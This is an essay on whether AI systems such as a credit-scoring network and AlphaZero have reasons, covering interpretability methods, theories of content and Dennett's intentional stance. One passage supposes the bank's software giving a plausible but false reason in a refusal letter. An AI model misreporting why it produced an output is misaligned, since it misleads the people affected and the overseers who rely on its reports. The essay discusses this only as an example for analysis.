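# Inferring an AI system's reasons from its internal states

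## What it means to ask for a model's reasons

Inferring an AI system's reasons from its internal states means explaining one of its outputs, such as a chess move or a credit score, by examining the numbers the system computed while producing it. Philosophers ask whether anything inside a machine can be a reason in the sense in which a person has reasons. Computer scientists, mostly in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), build methods for finding which features of a case an output depends on. The two groups often use the same words to mean different things. A sentence like "the model gave her a low score because of her debts" can express at least five claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

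### Lucie and her score

Cappelen and Dever's philosophy book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021) opens with an invented mortgage application. Lucie applies to her bank online and soon learns that it has turned her down because her credit score, 550, is too low. A neural network called SmartCredit, rather than an employee, calculated the score.

Lucie first asks what the number means. The bank tells her that it is a credit score and measures how creditworthy she is. She could have guessed that, so she asks what gives the number that meaning. Why does a figure on a screen count as an assessment of her, rather than of something else or of nothing? The bank can only describe the machinery, a mass of simple units that a training procedure adjusted on the records of earlier borrowers. She then asks how facts about units and numbers amount to a judgment of her creditworthiness,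 and the bank has no answer.

Cappelen and Dever compare Lucie's case with that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They ask what reasons AlphaZero had for making a move and what reasons SmartCredit had for returning 550. They think the question about meaning has to come first, because reasons depend on content (what a state or an output is about and what it means). The output must have content, or there is nothing to justify, and the reason must also have content, for instance that Lucie's debts are large, or it cannot justify anything.

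### Why the raw numbers do not help

With older software, the bank's description might have been enough. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions up to 12 moves ahead with algorithms its designers had written. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the journalist Oliver Whang's remark that there was no mystery about what went on inside such machines. In principle, anyone could look up the rule that made Deep Blue rate a position poorly, but nobody writes such rules for a neural network.

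A network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the numbers that the middle layers produce for a particular case are the network's hidden states, or activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes activations as temporary states that belong to one computation, and weights as the more permanent store of what the network has learned. SmartCredit uses the same weights for every applicant but produces new hidden states for each. Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The network scores some past borrowers, and a procedure compares the scores with how the loans turned out and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the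 error. Training repeats these steps a very large number of times.

A toy network might have two inputs, yearly income and total debt, both in thousands, and a single hidden unit that gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1. For an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, the hidden state is 30. The network multiplies this by 5 and adds 400 to produce an output of 550. This network is easy to interpret because a person chose the weights and labelled the unit.

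In a real network, nobody did either. The network may have millions or billions of weights, and one hidden unit may combine hundreds of inputs. The bank could print out every number that SmartCredit computed for Lucie, and the printout would completely describe how it calculated her score of 550 but contain no reference to debt. To get from "this unit had the value 0.83" to "her debts were too large", someone has to connect the unit with a feature of her finances and then show that the connection affected her score.

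### Kinds of reason

Lucie could be asking for any of the three kinds of reason that philosophers of action distinguish. A normative reason favours an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason explains why the action happened, and it need not favour the action or have motivated the agent.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Maria Alvarez gives the example of John, who punches Peter because he finds out that Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal, a fact about Peter, motivates John. John's knowledge of the betrayal is a fact about John that explains the punch, but it is not his reason for punching Peter. Whether the betrayal justifies the punch is a separate question, and John may well be wrong about it.

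In Lucie's case, any missed payments would be a normative reason for a low score. The size of some weight in SmartCredit helps to explain the score, but it is plainly not a consideration that anyone acted on. She seems to want the motivating reason, which a machine might not have. Cappelen and Dever ask whether explainable AI should be modelled on motivating or explanatory reasons in humans. They note that many writers don't distinguish the two, and they side with those who do.

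Othello kills Desdemona for being unfaithful, but she has not been. An infidelity that never happened cannot have caused anything, so Othello's belief in it explains the killing. Similarly, suppose a chess network receives an accurate description of the board but moves its king away from a mating attack that does not exist. If the attack was its reason for the move, then the attack existed only as the content of something in the network, just as the infidelity existed only in Othello's belief. Philosophers disagree, partly over terminology, about whether a false consideration is a reason or merely an apparent one. On either usage, a system with nothing in it that could be false cannot act on a mistake about the board, even if it makes a bad move.

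### Five claims about a factor, and one about a report

Here, a factor is any feature of the case that might bear on the output, such as an exposed king or a large debt. People who say that a model did something "because of" a factor may be making any of the first five claims below, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The claim about reports is of a different type because it concerns the system's statements about itself.

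| Claim | Chess network | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the output would change if the factor changed | If the enemy king stood behind its pawns, the network would choose another move | If Lucie owed less, her score would be above 550 |
| Encoding: an observer can recover the factor from a hidden state | From the activations alone, a researcher can tell whether the king is exposed | From the activations alone, a researcher can tell whether an applicant owes a lot |
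| Use: the rest of the network relies on that hidden state to produce the output | Erasing the state changes the move | Replacing the state with one from a debt-free applicant raises the score |
| Representation: the state has the factor as its content and could be wrong about it | The state marks a safe king as exposed, and this is a mistake | The state marks a solvent applicant as deep in debt, and this is a mistake |
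| Reason: the factor, as represented, is the reason for the output | The network attacks because the king is exposed | The model returns 550 because Lucie's debts are large |
| Report: what the system says about itself gives that reason | The program prints "the king was exposed", and that was the reason | The letter with the score cites her debts, and they were the reason |

Dependence is the easiest of these to establish, because a researcher can change the debt on the form, run the model again and compare the results without looking inside. Dependence does not guarantee encoding, though. In the toy network, every extra thousand of debt lowers the applicant's score by 5 points, but an income of 60 with debts of 30 gives the same hidden state, 30, as an income of 40 with debts of 10, so nobody could work out the debt from that state. A chess network might likewise combine the safety of the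 king and the count of pieces into one total. Large networks have so many hidden units that a factor will seldom be lost this completely, but a researcher who looks at only one layer or a few units can easily run into the problem.

A network can also encode information without using it. If the toy network had a second hidden unit that copied the number of years the applicant has lived at her address, but had an output weight of zero, anyone could read the years off that unit, yet the score would be the same whatever they were. Encoding would hold without dependence, so the claims are not strictly a ladder. Similarly, a chess network could have a unit that tracks whether the king is exposed but has no effect on the choice of move.

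This gap also arises outside toy examples. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and they separate four things a state may do: carry information, carry information relevant to the system's goals, carry it in a format the system could exploit, and actually affect what happens downstream. One of their cases is an image network trained only to classify the object in a picture. A linear decoder can still recover the object's pose from the network's middle layers. They point out that a successful decoder shows that the information is available but cannot show that the system uses it.

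Whether a hidden state encodes a factor also depends on the decoder. The signals leaving the retina in some sense already contain an object's identity, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. By that standard, a raw list of the pieces on a chessboard "encodes" an exposed king. Researchers therefore tend to use probes, which are small models, often linear, trained to read a factor off hidden states. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in another format. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene by changing a hidden state and observing what follows.

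Suppose a researcher erases a state that correlates with exposed kings, and the model's move changes. The state still might not represent an exposed king. For example, it might also be active in some positions where the king is safe but a bishop stands on a long diagonal. The state could then represent an exposed king and be wrong in the bishop positions, or it could represent "exposed king or bishop on the long diagonal" and never be wrong. Erasing it has the same effect on the move under both descriptions, so the experiment can't show which is correct. The same problem arises for a credit model with a state that responds both to heavy debtors and to applicants who have just moved house.

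Baker and colleagues illustrate the point with electrical outlets that look like faces. If a brain region responds to both faces and outlets, then judged by correlation alone it correctly registers "face or outlet". Its responses to outlets count as mistakes only if we add that the region's job is to help recognise people. Something besides the correlation has to supply the standard, and for a network the candidates include the task, the training and the users' purposes. Many things carry information without any such standard. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, but a tree with a missing ring has not made an error.

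Accounts differ on whether part of a model must be able to misrepresent a property in order to represent it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case in which the third criterion is useful. A network almost carries out a procedure for telling whether two things are the same, but it treats a pair of different inputs as if they matched. Saying that it misrepresents them as the same helps explain why it then gives the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to Harding's first two but drops the third.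 It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves, and so do not belong in a list of diagnostic criteria.

A researcher might well recognise a representation without having seen it be wrong. But the chess network can retreat from an imaginary attack only if it has a state that can be false, and for reasons to work in machines as they did for Othello, error must be possible.

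Ordinary human cases are the best guide to when something a system represents is also a reason it acts on. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may have both in mind and act on only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson used such cases in an influential argument that motivating reasons are causes, since the reason someone acts on seems to differ from one they merely have in that it produced the action. If he is right, interventions are the right kind of evidence, but they are not sufficient, because a consideration can affect a decision even though it counts against what was done. The person in the example may also give some weight to a second, considerate neighbour and still hoover.

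For example, SmartCredit might represent and use Lucie's ten years in the same job, and they might raise her score by 30 points, but they are not why it came out as low as 550. In the chess case, the network's own king may also be exposed, and the state that represents this may lower the rating of the attacking move the network still chooses.

Even a factor that pushed the output the right way may not be a reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing to be said for having them on. His behaviour has causes, but he seems to do it for no reason. Many philosophers conclude that to act for a reason, an agent must in some way take a consideration to favour the action. A credit model that subtracts 5 points for every thousand of debt could be much like the man with the radios. Critics of this requirement suggest that animals and small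 children act for reasons without having any notion of a reason, in which case the requirement is too strict. Whether a chess network or a credit model can act for reasons depends heavily on whether the requirement is correct.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses a formal theory of reasons to compute how strongly each unit in a network "speaks for" various propositions. For example, a group of five neurons in a language model might speak most strongly for the proposition that a prompt has a positive sentiment. This is "reason" in the sense of evidence. A unit in SmartCredit could speak strongly for "this applicant owes a lot" even if Lucie's score rested on something else. The method can therefore help show what hidden states encode or represent, but it doesn't establish the motivating reason.

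Cappelen and Dever themselves now go much further about chatbots. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes, wants and wonders. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the thesis and criticises them for not exploring what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. An agent like that would have motivating reasons in the ordinary sense. But the thesis is about a system that converses, and applying it to SmartCredit would need further argument.

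The claim about reports needs its own evidence, because a system may have one reason and state another, or state the right one by luck. Suppose that the bank's software attaches a sentence to each refusal, and that Lucie's letter plausibly but falsely cites insufficient income when her debts brought the score down. AlphaZero gives no explanation for its moves at all. According to The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a chess engine with hand-designed evaluation, DeepMind invited the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Woman International Master, to analyse its play. Such experts can give normative reasons for a move, which are considerations in its favour, but the games alone cannot show whether AlphaZero made the move for any of those reasons.

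The same doubt applies to explanations from separate software. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that the prevailing methods of explainable AI often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision, and they see this as a reason against requiring explainability by law.

### Three positions

Those who think that talk of a model's reasons can be literally true fall into three camps. Externalists hold that the content of a system's states and outputs comes largely from outside it, from its training history and the practices of the people around it. Interpretationists hold that a system has a reason when it is useful to treat it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires would make sense of its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a working definition of this type, usually called the intentional stance, and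 warns that the beliefs of language models shift with context far more than those of people or animals. The third camp holds that reasons are internal states that have content and help to cause the output. Sceptics reject all three views and hold that SmartCredit's output of 550 is a number that people find useful but that doesn't mean anything.

The camps first disagree about what fixes content. If a random process happened to produce a network with exactly SmartCredit's weights, and no bank had ever used it and no borrower's record had gone into it, an externalist would say that its 550 was not about credit. An interpretationist who placed the network in a bank tomorrow could describe it just as she describes SmartCredit. Those who believe in internal states disagree about this case, because some think a state gets its content from its history and others think it gets its content from its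 present role in the network.

The two views also disagree about whether a system's reasons depend on its internal workings. Suppose two chess networks choose the same move in every position, but one works through the opponent's replies and the other matches the position to stored patterns. If reasons are patterns in behaviour, the two networks have the same reasons for every move. If reasons are internal causes, only the network that works through the replies can have moved its rook because of what the opponent would do next. We could not tell which network that is by watching them play, however many games we saw.

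## Whether the outputs mean anything: the sceptic and the externalist

A bank can make good use of SmartCredit without assuming that its scores mean anything. Suppose one applicant in ten defaults, and 30 per cent of those who default had scores below 560, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, 30 future defaulters and 45 good borrowers score below 560, so an applicant in that group has a 40 per cent chance of defaulting, four times the average. This gives the bank a sound reason to reject Lucie, who scored 550. The calculation uses only frequencies, and it would give the same result if SmartCredit flashed a light for risky applicants instead of printing a number.

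A sceptic about content thinks that 550 has no content and is evidence of risk only in the way that tree rings are evidence of a tree's age. If reasons need content, SmartCredit had no reasons for returning 550. Lucie could then ask only what caused the number, as a botanist might ask what caused a narrow ring.

### The engineer's case

The sceptic in *Making AI Intelligible* is Alfred, a fictional engineer who builds AI systems. Cappelen and Dever based him on developers they had talked to, who were friendly but regarded philosophy as lunchtime entertainment. Alfred wants lower error rates and doesn't see how a theory of meaning would help.

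Alfred does not object to people saying that 550 "means" Lucie is likely to default, as long as nobody takes it literally. He treats other systems the same way. When a doctor uses SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles, and then tells a patient that a mole is probably malignant, Alfred thinks only the doctor has made a claim. Likewise, when a judge cites COMPAS, which estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, only the judge is calling the defendant a high risk.

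Alfred's best argument is about a self-driving car. At first, a program beeps when there is a pedestrian in the road, and the driver swerves. Later, engineers connect the program to the steering and remove the beep. Alfred cares only that the car misses the pedestrian, and he can explain how it does so without mentioning what the beep meant. A bank could similarly send SmartCredit's output straight to a program that refuses loans. Nobody would then read the number 550, and it would be one more quantity inside a machine, like a voltage.

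Late in the book, Cappelen and Dever admit that they wrote the dialogue to suit themselves, and they offer Alfred a better position, the "No-Content-Just-Evidence view". On this view, the output of a well-trained stop-sign detector is evidence of a stop sign because the detector is reliable, and we can form beliefs from the output without attributing any content to it. Alfred no longer has to find a human speaker behind every output. He can also accept much of what Lucie would want to tell the bank, such as that 60 per cent of people with scores like hers repay, or that the frequencies come from a different sort of borrower. But on this view she cannot literally say that SmartCredit was wrong about her.

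### Swapped labels and stop signs

Suppose SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%" and the doctor then says that the mole is probably malignant. If only the doctor's words have content, it is odd that they match the printout so well. Alfred explains the match by pointing to the programmer, who chose the labels so that doctors would know what to say. On this version of his view, the printout does have a meaning, but it is the programmer's, because she is using the program to communicate.

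Suppose the programmer leaves the network alone but changes the label, so that the same result prints as "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If her choice of words determined what the result meant, SkinVision would have become bad legal software. Alfred rejects this because the network's training history made it a medical detector. Cappelen and Dever then give an example without words. A car's stop-sign detector signals with a red light, and its programmer privately decides that the light will indicate giraffes. Nothing in the code changes, and it would be strange to say that the car now has a poor giraffe detector.

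These cases count strongly against the idea that programmers speak through their programs, but less against Alfred's original view. If someone replaced the markings on a barometer with the names of murder suspects, the needle would still respond to air pressure, and we could explain this without assuming that its position means anything. When Alfred says that training made SkinVision a medical detector, he may mean only that training made its results a good indicator of cancer. An externalist would add that training made the results about cancer, but we can't settle whether to add this by swapping the labels.

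Cappelen and Dever challenge the evidence view by asking what the stop-sign detector reliably detects. Training gave it a vast set of weights that make the light blink for photographs with some structural property, which they call S. S may be too complicated for any human to grasp. Most of the stop-sign photographs in the training set had S and most of the others did not, but they ask why S should go with stop signs in new photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, in which case they must have picked up different properties.

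Adversarial images illustrate the worry. Someone alters a picture slightly to change a network's output, for example by putting bits of coloured tape on a sign or adding a layer of pixels that people can't see. A person still sees a stop sign, but the light stays off. Cappelen and Dever conclude that S and stop signs don't always occur together. Because S makes the light blink, they think the match with stop signs in training gives us no reason to rely on the detector in new cases. SmartCredit might similarly have picked up a pattern of purchases and social media activity that went with default among past borrowers but won't among future ones.

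This argument seems too strong. Engineers can test a detector on thousands of photographs not used in training, taken on the roads where the car will drive, and success there is ordinary inductive evidence that S goes with stop signs on those roads. The match is also not a coincidence, because light from the signs produces the pixels that have S. Similarly, a common type of smoke alarm responds to light scattering off particles, so steam can set it off, but an alarm sounding in a hallway is still good evidence of fire. Alfred can say that the stop-sign detector is reliable in ordinary traffic but not when someone tries to fool it.

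Alfred has more trouble describing what goes wrong in the altered pictures. As Cappelen and Dever point out, calling them misclassified assumes that the output was about stop signs. If the detector simply responds to S, it has responded correctly. Alfred has to say the error is the users', because they wanted evidence of stop signs and got something else. His position is coherent, but it implies that machines never get anything wrong.

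Cappelen and Dever say that their case against Alfred's evidence view is not conclusive, and that it shows only that working the view out would take a good deal of philosophy. They also conjecture that a complete theory of what makes a system reliable evidence would be close to a theory of content. Their reply therefore shifts the burden of proof only slightly. Alfred must say what an output is reliable evidence of, and in what conditions, but he can often answer by running tests.

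The dialogue ends by comparing AI systems to people. Perhaps we could also stop attributing beliefs to each other and treat one another as obstacles to manoeuvre around, but we would lose something. Cappelen and Dever think we take content seriously in people because doing so lets us make sense of complicated behaviour, and that AI systems behave in complicated ways too. This argument is more persuasive for a chess network, which responds to an opponent over a whole game, than for a program that returns one number.

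### Is it only loose talk?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, return to the charge of loose talk, this time about chatbots. People who speak loosely can usually make clear how exact they are being. Someone who says that dinner will be ready in an hour can add "exactly" or "roughly". But "Claude roughly answered my question" means that the answer was not quite on the point, not that Claude did something a bit like answering. People also say "Simon answered the question and so did Claude", which would be odd if the verb were literal for Simon and loose for Claude. And most loose talk has a precise alternative that people sometimes use, but there is no stock phrase for what Claude supposedly did instead of answering.

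The same chapter replies to a more careful sceptic, who thinks users are playing make-believe with the chatbot's text as a prop, as children do when they use leaves as teacups. Children know they are pretending, get tired of it and change the rules when a prop breaks, but chatbot users do none of these things. They take "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in the same way every time, and if someone asks whether Claude really answered, they say it did.

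These observations are good evidence that users mean what they say, but sincere judgments can be false, as when people said that the sun went round the earth. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a further argument for treating users' judgments as data about chatbots. Their argument starts from our experience of conversation, but nobody converses with SmartCredit. A loan officer who says that SmartCredit "considered" Lucie's debts might well, if pressed, say only that the debts went into the calculation, as Alfred would predict.

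*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that people in this debate tend to argue about one mental capacity at a time. It treats *Going Whole Hog* as an exception, a broad defence of machine minds that stays neutral on consciousness. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute, which is still open, to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, more examples of clever output are unlikely to settle it.

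### Content from outside

Anyone who thinks that 550 does have content needs to explain where the content comes from. For some programs, it seems to come from the code. A short program can test whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5,008. When it prints that 5,009 is prime, the printed claim matches the calculation, because being prime means having no such divisor. Nothing in SmartCredit's weights corresponds to creditworthiness in this way. Cappelen and Dever think people draw the wrong conclusions from this. Some decide that networks have no content, some that the content is too alien for us to express, and some that better tools will find the content among the units.

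Some externalists compare searching an AI system's internal states for its reasons to examining a banknote under a microscope to find out why it is worth a dollar. Studying the fibres can't explain this, because the note's value comes from its relations to people and institutions. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed externalism in the 1970s as a similar view about people's words and thoughts.

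Kripke's theory of names is the easiest introduction to externalism. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who overhears talk of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can then refer to Feynman, even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is true of other people too. Most of his beliefs about Feynman could even be false. The chain of uses leading back to the baby determines whom he is talking about, and a complete map of his brain would not include that chain.

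Kripke's theory doesn't apply directly to SmartCredit, which has never pointed to a risky borrower and named the property, and has no intention of using a term as other speakers do. Cappelen and Dever argue that pointing and intending are peculiar to how humans give words content, and that a theory of content for machines should keep only the general structure. They call this "anthropocentric abstraction". Training then plays the role of the event that attaches a word to the world. People label past borrowers as high or low risk, and a scoring rule penalises SmartCredit's estimates when they disagree with the labels. On this proposal, the outputs are about high risk because training scored them against that property.

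It can be unclear which property the labels pick out. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of borrowers and wrongly marks three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. If the content is whatever the cases labelled "high risk" actually have in common, it may be "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which would make the three labels correct by definition. If the content depends on what Pat intended, it is high risk and the three labels are mistakes. Pat might also invent some borrowers to fill out the data. There is no fact about whether invented borrowers would have defaulted, so their labels record only what Pat thinks.

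The SmartCredit story has the same ambiguity. In the opening chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, the network learns from scores given by human assessors, but in the later discussion of Pat, it learns from labels that record who defaulted. A network trained on assessors' verdicts might produce scores about creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have said. The difference matters to Lucie because, if the assessors were prejudiced against people from her neighbourhood and the score is about their verdicts, a score that reflects their prejudice is correct.

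### Choosing between theories of content

The scoring rule also matters, because log-loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Let L be the probability SmartCredit assigns to a borrower being high risk, and let A be 1 if she is labelled high risk and 0 if not. The Brier penalty is (L − A)². The log-loss penalty is −log L if A is 1 and −log(1 − L) if A is 0. Both are averaged over all the cases, and lower is better. For a borrower who is high risk, an estimate of 0.01 gets a Brier penalty of 0.980 and a log-loss penalty of 2, using logarithms to base 10. A worse estimate of 0.001 gets penalties of 0.998 and 3, which is an increase of less than 2 per cent on the Brier score and 50 per cent on log-loss.

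Cappelen and Dever use this to build two versions of their theory. In the first, the content is the simplest property on which the network reliably gets a low Brier score. The second uses log-loss instead. The two versions may assign different contents if SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Cappelen and Dever imagine a case in which the content is "high risk" on the Brier version and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" on the log-loss version.

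Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to choose between such theories. Suppose Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and decides she has three traits. He is wrong about all of them, but a stranger in New Zealand called Ceres happens to have them. If we interpreted Alex so that as many of his beliefs as possible were true, we would take his "she" to refer to Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson recommends maximising Alex's knowledge instead. Alex can see that the woman is in front of him, so he knows something about Bea and nothing about Ceres. For machines, Cappelen and Dever would maximise the interpreters' knowledge, choosing the theory of content on which we learn the most from the outputs.

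This lets content depend on what users do. Suppose the bank never lends to bitcoin speculators. Then it needs SmartCredit's help only with people like Lucie, who is not a speculator, and "high risk" is the better interpretation because it gives the bank a good reason to refuse her. If the bank does lend to speculators, the broader interpretation gains some support, because it lets the bank know something true about them, whereas "high risk" would often be false of them. Two banks could therefore run identical networks with identical training histories and get outputs with different contents.

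Alfred will say this proves his point, because the meaning evidently belongs to the bank's practices and not to SmartCredit. An externalist can answer that a coin's value depends on practices too, and the coin is still worth something. I find that answer reasonable, but Alfred still gets much of what he wanted, since nothing in the machine alone makes its output about anything.

Knowledge-maximisation is also hard to reconcile with the argument about S. We don't know something if we are right about it only by luck. If S matched stop signs as unreliably as Cappelen and Dever suggest, treating the red light as being about stop signs would give us lucky true beliefs and no knowledge. Their own principle would then give us no reason to interpret it that way. So they need detectors to be about as reliable as Alfred needs them to be.

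### How 550 comes to be about Lucie

Training and use may connect the score with creditworthiness, but something must also connect it with Lucie. SmartCredit probably doesn't use her name. It receives a long list of details, and on a strict reading its output means only that someone who fits all of them is high risk. On that reading, if one of the details is false of Lucie, the output is not about her.

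Cappelen and Dever borrow a solution from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a body of information is about its dominant source, even if it describes that source badly. Evans imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Many years later, the villagers mistake a stranger for him. At first their information still comes mainly from the youth, but as they get to know the newcomer, the name gradually comes to refer to him. Similarly, if another woman's unpaid phone bill ends up in Lucie's file, the score is still about Lucie, though it may be wrong about her. If most of the file came from the other woman, the score would be about the other woman.

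Even this does not yet amount to a claim, because a list with "Lucie" and "high risk" on it names a person and a property without attributing the property to the person. Philosophers call the missing step predication. Peter Hanks, whose theory Cappelen and Dever discuss, thinks of it as sorting, and gives the example of wasps that have learned to fly towards the smell of explosives. A wasp that flies to an object sorts it with the things that smell of TNT. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication because its purpose is to produce judgments that guide action, in the same sense that the heart's purpose is to pump blood.

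SmartCredit's output has such a purpose, because its designers built it to guide lending and the bank uses it that way. On this account, 550 is about Lucie's creditworthiness because the network was scored against creditworthiness in training, her records are the main source of the file, and the number is meant to guide the decision on her application. The bank's use of the scale explains why 550 counts as poor. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether the purpose comes from the designers, from something like the system's own survival, or from the humans and the machine as a single system. They also don't settle whether the output amounts to an assertion.

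Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible* for *Philosophical Quarterly*, says its essential premise is that the linguistic outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as human texts. The book then asks how the outputs could have those contents. That is a fair description, and it explains why the account does little to persuade Alfred. He accepts every fact in the last paragraph about training, records and use, and thinks that together they explain why 550 is good evidence about Lucie.

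### Whether looking inside is a mistake

Cappelen and Dever end the book by arguing that explanation does not require knowledge of internal structure. People have always explained and justified what they do, and for most of history they knew nothing about the neural networks in their heads. Cappelen and Dever find it "exceedingly tempting" to go further and conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant. If it is, they say, studying a network's internal structure is the wrong way to make AI explainable, and they predict that the attempt is "bound to fail".

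The further step does not follow. People could tell that a leg was broken long before there were X-rays, but X-rays are still relevant to broken legs. The human case is also a poor guide to what we can do without when explaining machines. We can explain each other's actions because we can ask, because we have known each other for years, and because we want many of the same things. None of this is true of SmartCredit. If Lucie asks it why she got 550, it returns nothing, and neither she nor the bank can work out its reasons by imagining what they would have done in its place.

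Externalism doesn't support the step either. Cappelen and Dever explicitly say that internal states may partly determine content, and deny only that they determine it completely. Their banknote example can be used against them. A microscope won't explain why a dollar is worth a dollar, but it can show that a note is forged, because the fibres carry traces of where the note came from.

A more direct problem arises when two people get the same score for different reasons. Suppose Lucie and a man called Omar both score 550, she because of her debts and he because he has just lost his job. SmartCredit's training history, its purpose and the bank's use of it are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why debts lowered one score and unemployment the other. To find out, someone has to look at how the network processed each file. Tests of dependence would reveal a good deal, but not what the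 network computed along the way.

Another example in the book supports the same point. A bank trains a network to approve loans, using only the bank's financial results as feedback, and profits rise. Cappelen and Dever think it misses something to say that the network is looking for loans that will improve the bank's finances. If a human adviser gave that answer, we would suspect him of withholding his method, since he must be looking for some other property that serves the goal. They conclude that we don't know which property the network is looking for. But the training target and the social role are known in this example, so by their own account these external facts don't settle the question.

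*Going Whole Hog* makes the argument more carefully. Cappelen and Dever now say that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a full set of grammatical rules but who normally produces sentences by shortcuts, such as adapting remembered ones. The rules occasionally correct the shortcuts. A brain scan in mid-sentence would show only the shortcuts, yet she seems to be following the rules. The rules could even be outside her, in a consulting linguist or the habits of her community. A language model might likewise reason by the rules of logic without any visible logical steps inside it.

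This seems right about what makes her sentences correct or incorrect, but what produced them is a separate question. Suppose a bank trains SmartCredit to judge ability to repay, and the network uses applicants' postcodes as a shortcut. By analogy with the speaker, SmartCredit is following the rule about ability to repay. That gives Lucie a standard by which her score may be wrong, but only someone who studies the shortcut can tell her that her postcode lowered it.

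The argument against sufficiency is stronger. Researchers sometimes search for the image that most strongly activates a unit in an image network, see what looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever reply that the image is just a pattern of pixels and that the researchers supplied the word "snout". If a patch of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina. They allow that something about the network might make the unit a snout detector, and that internal evidence combined with philosophical argument might show that it is one.

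### Content for hidden states

In the story, Lucie points to the number 13,483, which one unit in the network has produced, and asks what it indicates about her. The bank answers that no single point in the network means anything. *Making AI Intelligible* focuses on outputs and leaves internal states for later work. But if SmartCredit has reasons for its scores, Lucie's question needs a better answer than the bank's.

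Anchoring, at least in its simple form, doesn't give the hidden units content. Nobody labels them, and training scores them only through the final output. If that were enough to give them content, every unit would be about high risk, and Lucie would learn nothing about why she scored badly. Social use doesn't give them content either, because the bank never looks at them.

The appeal to purpose is more promising. The heart's purpose is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood. Suppose one of SmartCredit's units becomes more active as an applicant's debts rise and lowers the score, and that training strengthened its connections because past borrowers with large debts tended to default. Then we could say that the unit's purpose is to register heavy debt, and that its activation is an error when the applicant owes nothing. This account of a hidden state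 would be externalist, because the content depends on the training history, and a duplicate of the network that arose by chance would lack it. The content might still be ambiguous if heavy debt always accompanied something else in the training data.

To apply the account, though, a researcher has to know what the unit responds to, how it affects the score and why training kept it. The researcher couldn't learn any of this from the training records alone, so an externalist who wants to assign content to hidden states has to look inside the network as well as at its history.

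## The view that reasons are patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists begin with a chess network's moves or scores, rather than its history or hidden states. On their view, the network has a reason for a move if treating it as a player with beliefs and aims is the best way to predict its play, and anyone who watches enough games can find out whether it is.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the electrical signals through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine runs as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971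 were already too complex for even their own programmers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player works out what a rational opponent would do, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information the machine has. That information may be false, and it may include the player's weaknesses, such as a fondness for exchanging knights for bishops.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that the interpreter ascribes the beliefs and desires the system ought to have. The beliefs it ought to have are roughly all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation of how the system acquired it. In one of Dennett's examples, a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that doing so would lead to losing its rook, which it doesn't want.

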